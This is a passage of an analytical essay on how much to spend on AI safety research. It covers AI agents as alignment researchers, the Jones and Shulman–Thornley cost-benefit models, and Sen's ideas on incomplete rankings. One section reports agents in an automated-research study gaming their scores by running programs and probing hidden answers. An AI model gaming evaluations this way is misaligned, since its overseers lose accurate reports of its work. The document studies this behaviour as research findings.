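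Forum commenters suggested ways to include this in the calculator. The student proposed a 90% chance that each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, for an average cut of 8%. Another commenter pointed to a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which a small alignment project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, the chance that the effect is good is 70%. If good and bad effects are equally large, the expected harm cancels about 43% of the expected benefit. If bad effects are more than 2.3 times as large as good ones, the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit.

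It may be even less clear whether AI governance work does more good than harm. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* says that Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, thought almost all the AI governance projects he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. Funders can often reduce this doubt by asking who would use a project's results and how. Answering that requires details about the particular project, which an estimate of the effect of doubling the whole field does not include.

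### AI systems as safety researchers

AI systems now do some safety research themselves, so the field's output can grow much faster than its staff. If AI agents multiplied the total amount of useful safety research by ten, the field would double about 3.3 times. If each doubling cuts the risk by 5%, as in the career calculator, the risk would fall by about 16%. But this assumes that the agents' work is as useful as the research people have already done.

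Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the most striking result so far. The experiment, from April 2026, concerned a stand-in for the problem of supervising systems smarter than people. A small, weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one, and the aim is to get the stronger model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Researchers measure the share of the performance gap they recover:

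**share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)**

If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80 with correct answers, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

Two people spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their work cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 an hour.

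The comparison favours the agents, because they worked for far more hours and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which they had worked on when developing it. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was only half a point, which *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* puts within the range of chance. They had tried only one idea and suspected that they had not applied it well.

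Some agents also cheated. On a coding task, the student was supposed to predict whether programs were correct, but one agent ran the programs and read off the answers. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score moved. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they detected, but none of the researchers had foreseen these tricks.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying each one on a small model for about half an hour. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's original safety score and a perfect one. They also improved results on larger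 models and on a safety test the agents had never seen.

The agents beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which people proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the computing power for training.

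Both studies come from Anthropic's research programmes and use its models, and both gave the agents a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two open research questions from unpublished conference papers, and they did much worse. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, as well as computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

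The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and came up with ideas similar to the authors'. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to settle anything, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviews pointed out many of the faults the authors later criticised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions failed in much the same way.

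Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The questions also came from general AI research rather than safety research. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's studies is plausible, because the agents did well when they could try many approaches and score each one, and badly when they had to judge whether a question had been answered. Safety research needs both kinds of work, so the agents' success on known faults should raise an estimate of Δp much more for those faults than for the whole field.

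### Why more output may add little

Agents can produce research so cheaply that a funder can learn very little from the amount of it. The agents in the August study produced 1,601 methods, each with a short paper. Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from eleven leading institutions over about five years, but the agents' higher count doesn't mean they did more for safety than those researchers.

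Many studies can also share the same mistake. Suppose each of 100 studies has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are wrong is negligible. But if they all rely on one test that has a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all 100 are wrong is still 10%, and the last 99 studies add almost no evidence.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI-run research is especially prone to shared errors. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same training. Training a model to produce research that people approve of also removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. More research could therefore increase the risk by giving a company a large and convincing body of evidence for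 releasing a dangerous system, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

Chen and colleagues chose known faults partly to avoid this problem, since they could judge a method by its test score rather than by a person's opinion. But the score is only a proxy for safe behaviour in use. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

As agents get cheaper, the ability to check their work becomes the scarce resource. If a team can properly check 100 results a year, producing 20,000 instead of 200 helps only if someone can tell which 100 deserve attention. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two projects because grading each one took experts days. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is moving to the design of tests that agents can improve against without exploiting the tests' flaws. But checking is not yet the limit everywhere. In Wen and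 colleagues' experiment, people needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them.

Computing power may also become scarce. Training each of 1,601 methods for half an hour on one chip takes about 800 chip-hours. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a system works on its own for days. If each method needed a three-day run on one chip, all 1,601 would take about 115,000 chip-hours. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research will therefore improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. If they are right, a funder who pays for more agents without more chips or more checking will get more untested ideas.

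## Putting a price on the risk that research removes

Turning an estimate of Δp into a budget requires multiplying it by V, the value of avoiding the catastrophe. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the best-known calculations for AI safety use that price.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for tiny changes in risk, not a sum for which anyone would agree to die.

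Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk of death, or by observing their choices, such as what they spend on smoke alarms or how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

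Agencies use this figure to compare the deaths a proposed safety rule would prevent with its cost, as in the earlier airbag example. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required this kind of analysis for major regulations, and courts have struck down some rules when agencies gave the results too little consideration. Agencies also discount later benefits at rates from 2% to 7% a year. At 7%, preventing a death ten years from now counts for about half as much as preventing one today.

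### Jones's short calculation

Jones applied this price to AI, using a round $10 million. At that price, an American should be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger will come within the next twenty years, the payment can be spread over that time at $5,000 a year, which he puts at about 5% of GDP. He considers a 1% risk conservative. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

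He compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home and doing less business, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If people will sacrifice that much to avoid a 0.3% risk, they might sacrifice at least as much to avoid a larger one.

The comparison is loose because the 0.3% died despite the precautions, so the figure does not show how many deaths the lost 4% prevented. Jones points out that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

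The 28% and the $5,000 a year are both prices for removing an entire risk. To work out how much to spend, Jones needed a model in which spending removes only part of the risk.

### The planner's problem

The model has a single planner who divides everyone's income between consumption and safety:

**choose x to maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y**

Income is y, spending on safety is x, and c is what remains for people to consume. The benefit they get from consuming it is u(c). δ(x) ("delta") is the probability of extinction at that level of spending, so 1 − δ(x) is the chance of surviving to enjoy V, the value of life afterwards. β ("beta") discounts the future by 1% a year. The planner should keep spending until the next dollar raises the chance of survival by an amount worth exactly as much as the consumption given up, which happens when V × Δp has fallen to C.

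How fast the risk falls depends on the total spent, measured in years of GDP:

**δ = δ₀ × (1 − φ) + δ₀ × φ × (1 − ξ)^(years of GDP spent)**

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the remaining removable risk that each year's worth of GDP eliminates. In the central case the risk starts at 1%, and both φ and ξ are 50%. The first year's worth of GDP cuts the risk to 0.75% and the second cuts it to 0.625%, but no amount of money can bring it below 0.5%.

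The best share of GDP, s, then satisfies this condition:

**s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v**

η ("eta") is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. As a first pass, Jones sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, which gives 1.8% of GDP. The full solution uses these values:

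| Input | Central value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The planner gives no weight to future generations. In the central case, the model also reduces the value of a life to about 120 years of consumption, because a typical 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger comes.

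With the central values, the planner spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This spending totals 1.58 years of GDP, removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

### Which input moves the answer most

Jones changed one input at a time and solved the model again:

| Input, with the low and high values | Best share of GDP at the low value | At the high value | Difference |
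|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (0.5%, 2%) | 8.3% | 23.2% | 14.9 points |
| Share that money can remove (20%, 80%) | 5.9% | 20.8% | 14.9 points |
| Value of a life ($5 million, $15 million) | 8.3% | 20.2% | 11.9 points |
| Years until the danger comes (5, 20) | 16.9% | 10.2% | 6.7 points |
| Removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (20%, 80%) | 7.2% | 12.5% | 5.3 points |

The starting risk and the share of it that money can remove matter most. This is partly because their ranges are wider. The high value for each is four times the low one, compared with three times for the value of a life.

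The last row is odd because both results are below the central 15.8%. If spending a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk, the planner can eliminate most of it for less money. If it eliminates only 20%, much of the spending is no longer worthwhile.

When spending works badly enough, the best amount is zero. By Jones's approximation, this happens when

**ξ × T × W < 1**

where W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the central case, W is 0.6 and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6 and the planner would spend nothing. The same would happen if money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

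Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. He repeated them with some concern for future people and with a starting risk of up to 10%:

| | Main version | Some weight on future people | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which the best amount is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

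In the main version, optimal spending falls between zero and 1% of American GDP in fewer than 2% of the simulations. In the rest, it is either nothing or more than 1%, which was $310 billion a year when Gilson reported the results in January 2026. The share of simulations with no spending, about a third, depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that safety spending is useless. In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1% of GDP "is optimal" in most scenarios, but had softened this to "can be justified" by March.

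### A cost that the model seems to count once

The paper's central result does not fit the price it starts from, the $10 million a life that Jones took from the government. In the central case, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, lowers everyone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a person at that price. The country would be paying $34 million for each expected American death it prevented, more than three times the starting price. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, would return only about 40 cents each.

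The likely cause is the length of the period. The model in effect counts the benefit of ten years of spending but the sacrifice of only one. Ten years of spending lower the risk ten times as fast as one year would, but the sacrifice appears in the planner's problem only once, as u(c), and the model weighs it against a life measured in single years of consumption.

If the planner counts the sacrifice in all ten years, the best amount to spend is zero in the central case and for every value in the table of single changes, although spending that eliminates 80% of the removable risk is very nearly worthwhile. The averages from the simulations would fall too.

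The corrected model can still produce large budgets. If the starting risk is 5%, the lower of the two medians in the survey of AI researchers, the planner should spend about 8% of GDP a year. The first-pass figure of 1.8%, spread over ten years, becomes 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion. That is still roughly thirty times what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety in 2026. The correction doesn't change the $5,000 a year in the short calculation, because Jones had already divided that payment by the number of years.

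### Counting future people, and paying for certainty

Most people care at least a little about those who come after them. In one extension, Jones adds a single future generation, as large as the present population, and values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, who has already lived about half of theirs. This raises the best share of GDP to spend from 15.8% to 29.5%. If the sacrifice is counted every year, even this modest concern for the future would raise the best share from zero to about 5%, or more than $1 trillion a year.

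*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, contains much larger figures because it prices something else. Their planner gives up a fixed share of consumption every year, for ever, in exchange for a future in which advanced AI is certain to be safe. When the danger is immediate extinction with probability p, their formula reduces to

**share given up = 1 − e^(−p × B)**

B measures how good the safe future is. B is about 21 if the economy grows by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%. The planner would then give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk and, by the same formula, about 19% to avoid a 1% risk.

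Fast growth explains only part of this. With growth of 5% a year, the planner would still give up 71% of consumption to avoid the 10% risk. In Growiec and Prettner's model the safe future lasts for ever, whereas Jones's main version counts only the remaining years of people already alive. Growiec and Prettner also chose mild risk aversion for these estimates. With the higher degree they consider realistic, the planner would give up nearly all consumption, and would build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%.

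These are prices for complete safety, so, as noted earlier, they don't show whether the next dollar of research is worth spending.

### What a government should pay for its own citizens

Shulman and Thornley start with a list of things to buy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics, which together imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. Such an event would kill at least five of every nine people, so an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

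They propose a set of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume that the measures would lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is deliberately cautious:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points, which prevents about 181,500 expected deaths among 330 million people.
2. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
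3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The measures therefore pass the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the result doesn't depend on distant generations. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. Using the department's main figure and a 3% discount rate as well would make it more than twenty times the cost.

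At most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for defences against pandemics. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000, but they don't separately estimate how much it would lower that risk.

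Some advocates of safety spending would go further and base policy on the huge number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley advise against asking governments to do this. They argue that voters would reject the taxes and that the extra money would buy little, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the most effective measures. They make an exception for goods that mainly help the future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each for such goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

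### Cheaper ways to save lives

The earlier comparison with GiveWell's charities, which save a life for about $5,000, lacked the cost of preventing a death through safety spending. These papers make it possible to estimate that cost.

In Jones's central case, the cost per American death prevented is $34 million. An extinction would kill everyone else too, so if the United States paid alone, the cost per death prevented worldwide would be about $1.4 million, nearly 300 times GiveWell's figure. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, spending $400 billion prevents 5 million expected deaths worldwide, at $80,000 each. If the measures lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000 each. A donor who wants to save as many living people as possible would still choose GiveWell's charities in all these cases, but at $16,000 per death, a modest concern for future people would be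 enough to change that choice.

Governments spend mostly on their own citizens, so their alternative is more often a safer road or a new drug than a charity abroad. Medical economists commonly value an additional year of healthy life at $50,000, a lower price than the Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 a year, which roughly allows for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s, their package would be worth $412 billion, just above its cost. At $50,000, the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth, though they believe that many of its parts would still be worth funding.

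### From small risks to extinction

People who choose a job or buy a helmet reveal what they would pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000. These amounts can't be scaled up to large risks. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million, which is more than most people could pay. Jones's model allows for this by making each remaining dollar of consumption more valuable as people give up more consumption. At the recommended spending of 15.8% of GDP, the value of a life falls from about 120 years of consumption to about 100.

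It is harder to tell whether the end of humanity is as bad as the sum of eight billion separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) looked at what the United States spends on another threat to everyone, asteroids. She roughly estimated that it spent at most $3 billion on asteroid defence in the decade from 2015, including a mission that changed an asteroid's course in 2022. If the work halved the danger, it lowered each American's risk over ten years by about 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a death ten years from now.

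Her calculation probably understates the implied value. Nearly half the risk she includes comes from asteroids big enough to destroy a city, and she counts each such strike as if it killed all 340 million Americans. Counting only the asteroids that could end civilisation raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still far below the official figures.

Low spending may also mean that governments neglect such risks, as advocates claim. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults said that asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether spending on very unlikely disasters is enough. She also sees signs of free riding, since most other countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defence.

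Valuing extinction as the sum of separate deaths could also understate its harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites evolutionary research suggesting that people should fear a risk that strikes everyone at once more than an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. If only some people die, the survivors can have children and the population can recover, which is impossible after an extinction. The asteroid budget suggests a lower value and the evolutionary argument a higher one, but neither is strong enough to replace the official figure.

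### More than a research budget

Jones's model covers anything that lowers the risk from AI, though people often cite his result as the right budget for AI safety research. One danger he considers is that someone uses an AI system to design a lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. Vaccines, protective equipment and laboratory controls could all reduce that danger without making any AI system safer.

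The Covid comparison supports the same point. Most of the 4% was lost income, and research was only a small part of the response. The closest equivalent for AI would be to develop it more slowly and accept the loss of income. Chevalier treats research and limits on development as different ways to pay for safety, and thinks limits may be harder to sustain, because countries that want quick growth could take more risks while others hold back. Jones has suggested a tax on the chips used for AI to fund safety research, and international controls modelled on those for nuclear weapons.

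Research alone also probably could not absorb the money. At $500,000 a year each, 1% of American GDP would employ about 620,000 safety researchers, more than 500 times the 1,100 people that one count found in the whole field in 2025. A planner who wanted to spend that much would have to put most of it into computing power or things other than research.

### The assumption about what spending achieves

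Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would remove anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, because no evidence supports a narrower range. His model also assumes that more spending never raises the risk. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points may well be right, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. They imagine many possible versions of the present world and find it plausible that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

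These guesses imply very different effects for the same money. In Jones's central case, the first $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 9 million. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption, an average $1 billion lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 400,000, over twenty times as much, though most of their money goes to pandemics. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 3.4 million. The reduction from Jones's first $1 billion is smaller than that, while the reduction from Shulman and Thornley's average $1 billion is several times larger, even after allowing for the people who would survive their catastrophe.

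The best amount to spend also depends on how quickly returns diminish. In Jones's formula, if a whole year's GDP were spent, the first billion dollars would achieve only about twice as much as the last, although most fields do their easiest work early. If each doubling of spending instead cut the risk by 5%, as in the career calculator described earlier, η would be about 0.07. With the sacrifice counted every year and a starting risk of 1%, the best amount would then be roughly 1% of GDP a year instead of zero. Both calculations assume that a life is worth $10 million. Jones's paper therefore shows that a price governments already use is high enough to support "too little", but only if the spending works, and the paper has no evidence on whether it does.

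## Reaching a verdict when valuations still differ

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long argued that people can often tell that one option is better than another even when they can't rank all the options or name the best one. His view contradicts the assumption behind the sceptical argument that nobody can call an amount of safety research too large or too small without an accepted measure of its worth.

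Two people can disagree about the ideal research budget and still agree that the present one should rise. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, makes a similar point about the abolition of slavery, which Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for. Sen imagines that Smith would have wanted a larger role for markets afterwards than Wollstonecraft, but they didn't need to agree on the ideal society to see that ending slavery would improve the one they had.

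People can also compare options without a common unit. Sen points out that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose a banana without measuring both fruits on the same scale. The lack of an accepted measure rules out only some comparisons, whereas the second premise of the sceptical argument implies that it rules out all of them.

### Best options and unbeaten ones

Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. In his example, Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, or from murdering a thousand people elsewhere, but he can't do both. However carefully he thinks, he may not find either choice at least as good as the other. He can still be sure that losing Nineveh is better than losing the whole of Iraq. Both of his choices are maximal and neither is optimal.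 He has good reason to take one of them and to reject anything worse than both.

Sen calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information would close it. His example is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't work out which was better. One stack was probably bigger, but either would have been better than starving. Much of the uncertainty about safety research is also tentative, since a good estimate of Δp would settle many of the disputes.

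A funder can't always wait for that estimate. Sen (1997) observes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. A government that postpones its decision about extra research has, in effect, chosen to add none this year.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

Two options may not be equally good even if neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice. It doesn't seem to, so the careers aren't equal either.

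Research budgets can follow the same pattern. Suppose someone can't rank a $100 billion programme against a $1 trillion one. Cutting $1 billion of waste from the smaller programme would improve it but would hardly settle which is better, so the two weren't equally good to begin with.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, running from Michelangelo down to the bad one. If one small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*,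 Chang treats parity and incomparability as separate phenomena.

Others, including John Broome, think the apparent gaps come from vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle which they are. "Better" may have borderline cases of the same kind.

The disagreement affects which choices count as rational. Sen and Raz would allow choosing any option that no other option beats. Chang would allow a choice between options on a par, but thinks that no choice between truly incomparable options can be objectively rational. On all of these views, some budgets can still be clearly too small or too large, even if no budget is exactly right.

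People who choose freely among unranked options can also lose money. Someone might leave music for law, then leave law for a worse musical career than the first, and finally pay to get the first one back. Each step looks reasonable, but the person ends up back at the start with less money. A government could do the same by expanding a research programme, closing it and paying to reopen it. Broome answers that choosing law over the good musical career also means choosing it over any worse one, so the person should stay in law unless they repudiate the earlier decision. A funder who picks one of several acceptable budgets therefore has reason to keep to it until the evidence changes.

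### The break-even effect of another $1 billion

A funder who doesn't know how much risk a project would remove can start by asking how much it would have to remove:

1. State V, the value of avoiding the catastrophe, and C, the opportunity cost of the research.
2. Divide C by V. The result is the break-even effect, the smallest reduction in risk at which the research repays its cost.
3. Ask whether the research is likely to reduce the risk by more than that.

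Suppose the decision is about a further $1 billion of research, and the best other use of the money is worth only what it costs. Three people value the avoidance of a catastrophe in different ways:

| Valuation | What it counts | V | Break-even effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 million American lives at $10 million each | $3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 3.4 million |
| B | The same lives at $1 million each | $3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 340,000 |
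| C | Only lost output, about one year of American GDP | $3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 30,000 |

Valuation C is extremely low. It gives no weight to the deaths themselves and assumes that output recovers after the equivalent of one lost year.

### Verdicts that hold under all three

A robust verdict is a judgement that holds under every valuation in a stated range. The procedure builds on the last one:

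1. State the highest and lowest valuations in the range, with a reason for stopping there.
2. Work out the break-even effect for each.
3. Compare both with the likely effect of the research.

If the $1 billion would lower the risk by more than 1 in 30,000, it is worth spending under all three valuations, and a budget without it is too small. If it would lower the risk by less than 1 in 3.4 million, it is not worth spending under any of them, and a budget with it would be too large. Between those figures, the answer depends on the valuation.

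Estimates of the effect fall in all three zones:

| Effect of the $1 billion | Worth buying under A? | Under B? | Under C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 million (Jones's central case) | No | No | No |
| 1 in 400,000 (Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption) | Yes | No | No |
| 1 in 100,000 (for illustration) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 in 14,000 (each doubling removes 5% of the risk) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

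The last row assumes a 1% risk and a rise in the field's total spending from $10 billion to $11 billion. The second row favours research, because most of the spending Shulman and Thornley propose would go to defences against pandemics.

The highest valuation of survival is about 110 times the lowest, while the largest estimate of the effect of research is more than 600 times the smallest. So in this example, uncertainty about what research achieves is larger than disagreement about what survival is worth.

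### A range of budgets that nobody can fault

The same assumptions also show how much to spend in total under each valuation. If the field starts at $10 billion and each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk, spending should stop at about $21 billion under valuation C, because the next $1 billion would lower the risk by less than 1 in 30,000. It should stop at about $200 billion under B and about $1.7 trillion under A.

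For someone who finds all three valuations reasonable and can't choose between them, every total from $21 billion to $1.7 trillion is maximal in Sen's sense. Increasing any of these budgets would be worse under C and cutting any of them would be worse under A, so none is too large or too small. But $3 trillion is too large, and $10 billion is too small because $21 billion is better under all three valuations. The unsettled range is enormous, but the sceptical argument works only if the range includes every possible amount.

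### If the money could return ten dollars elsewhere

Now suppose that the best other use of the money returns ten dollars for each dollar. C rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, and every break-even effect becomes ten times as large:

| Valuation | Break-even effect when the alternative returns $1 | When it returns $10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 340,000 |
| B | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 34,000 |
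| C | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 1 in 400,000 no longer justifies the purchase, even under valuation A. The most favourable estimate, 1 in 14,000, still justifies it under A and B but not under C. So none of the estimates now supports a verdict of "too little" under all three valuations.

The break-even effect also depends on what the ten dollars consist of. If the alternative is a health programme that prevents deaths at $1 million each, it returns ten dollars per dollar under A but only one under B, because each life is worth a tenth as much under B. The break-even effect is then the same under both. For $1 billion, the health programme would prevent 1,000 deaths, and research would have to lower the risk by 1 in 340,000 to prevent as many among 340 million people.

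The price of a life cancels out in a comparison of two life-saving programmes. Disagreeing about that price therefore gives people no reason to disagree about which programme is the better purchase, although they may disagree about whether to buy either.

### What the same buyer pays to reduce other risks

A third test compares a decision-maker's choices with one another:

1. Find the most that the decision-maker willingly pays to prevent one expected death from some other cause.
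2. Estimate what the next unit of safety research costs per expected death prevented.
3. If research is cheaper, the decision-maker is buying too little of it by their own standard. If it costs more, they should not buy that unit.

Step 1 uses the most they would pay because a bargain, such as airbags, can be worth much more to them than its price. The limit for American agencies is about $10 million per death prevented.

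If $1 billion of research lowers the risk by 1 in 400,000, it prevents 850 expected American deaths at about $1.2 million each. That easily meets the agencies' usual standard but exceeds the figure of about $750,000 per life implied by Chevalier's rough estimate for asteroid defence. The two standards conflict, but the test doesn't establish which one to change, and a government could respond by spending more on asteroid defence.

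Some advocates compare levels of risk more loosely. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continue. The number fell to five when they assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable.

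The comparison is good evidence that these experts are worried, but it leaves out the cost of reducing the risk. A risk can be intolerable even if the next research project would do nothing to reduce it. The experts' definition of a catastrophe also includes financial losses of $100 billion, a three-hundredth of the loss in valuation C. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the researchers recruited some of the experts through a public self-nomination form.

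The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a similar result from national security experts. Most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Their answers bear on whether to continue the AI race, but someone who gave them might prefer export controls or treaties to safety research.

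### When nobody knows the sign of the effect

The tests can't give a verdict if the research might as easily raise the risk as lower it. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, separates two kinds of ignorance about consequences. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her on the pavement. Both outcomes are equally plausible, so they cancel out in the helper's expectations and give no reason to hesitate.

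Greaves calls the more serious kind complex cluelessness. It arises when there are some reasons to expect one act to have much better unforeseen effects than another, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the arguments on each side aren't symmetrical.

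Safety research can be like the bednets. A method may prevent a disaster, or it may encourage a company to release a dangerous system. Greaves suggests representing this kind of doubt with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Suppose a funder takes two estimates seriously: on one, the $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 14,000, and on the other it raises the risk by the same amount. She considers three rules for such cases:

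| Rule | When a choice is permissible | Result for the $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No alternative is better on every estimate | The funder may buy or refuse |
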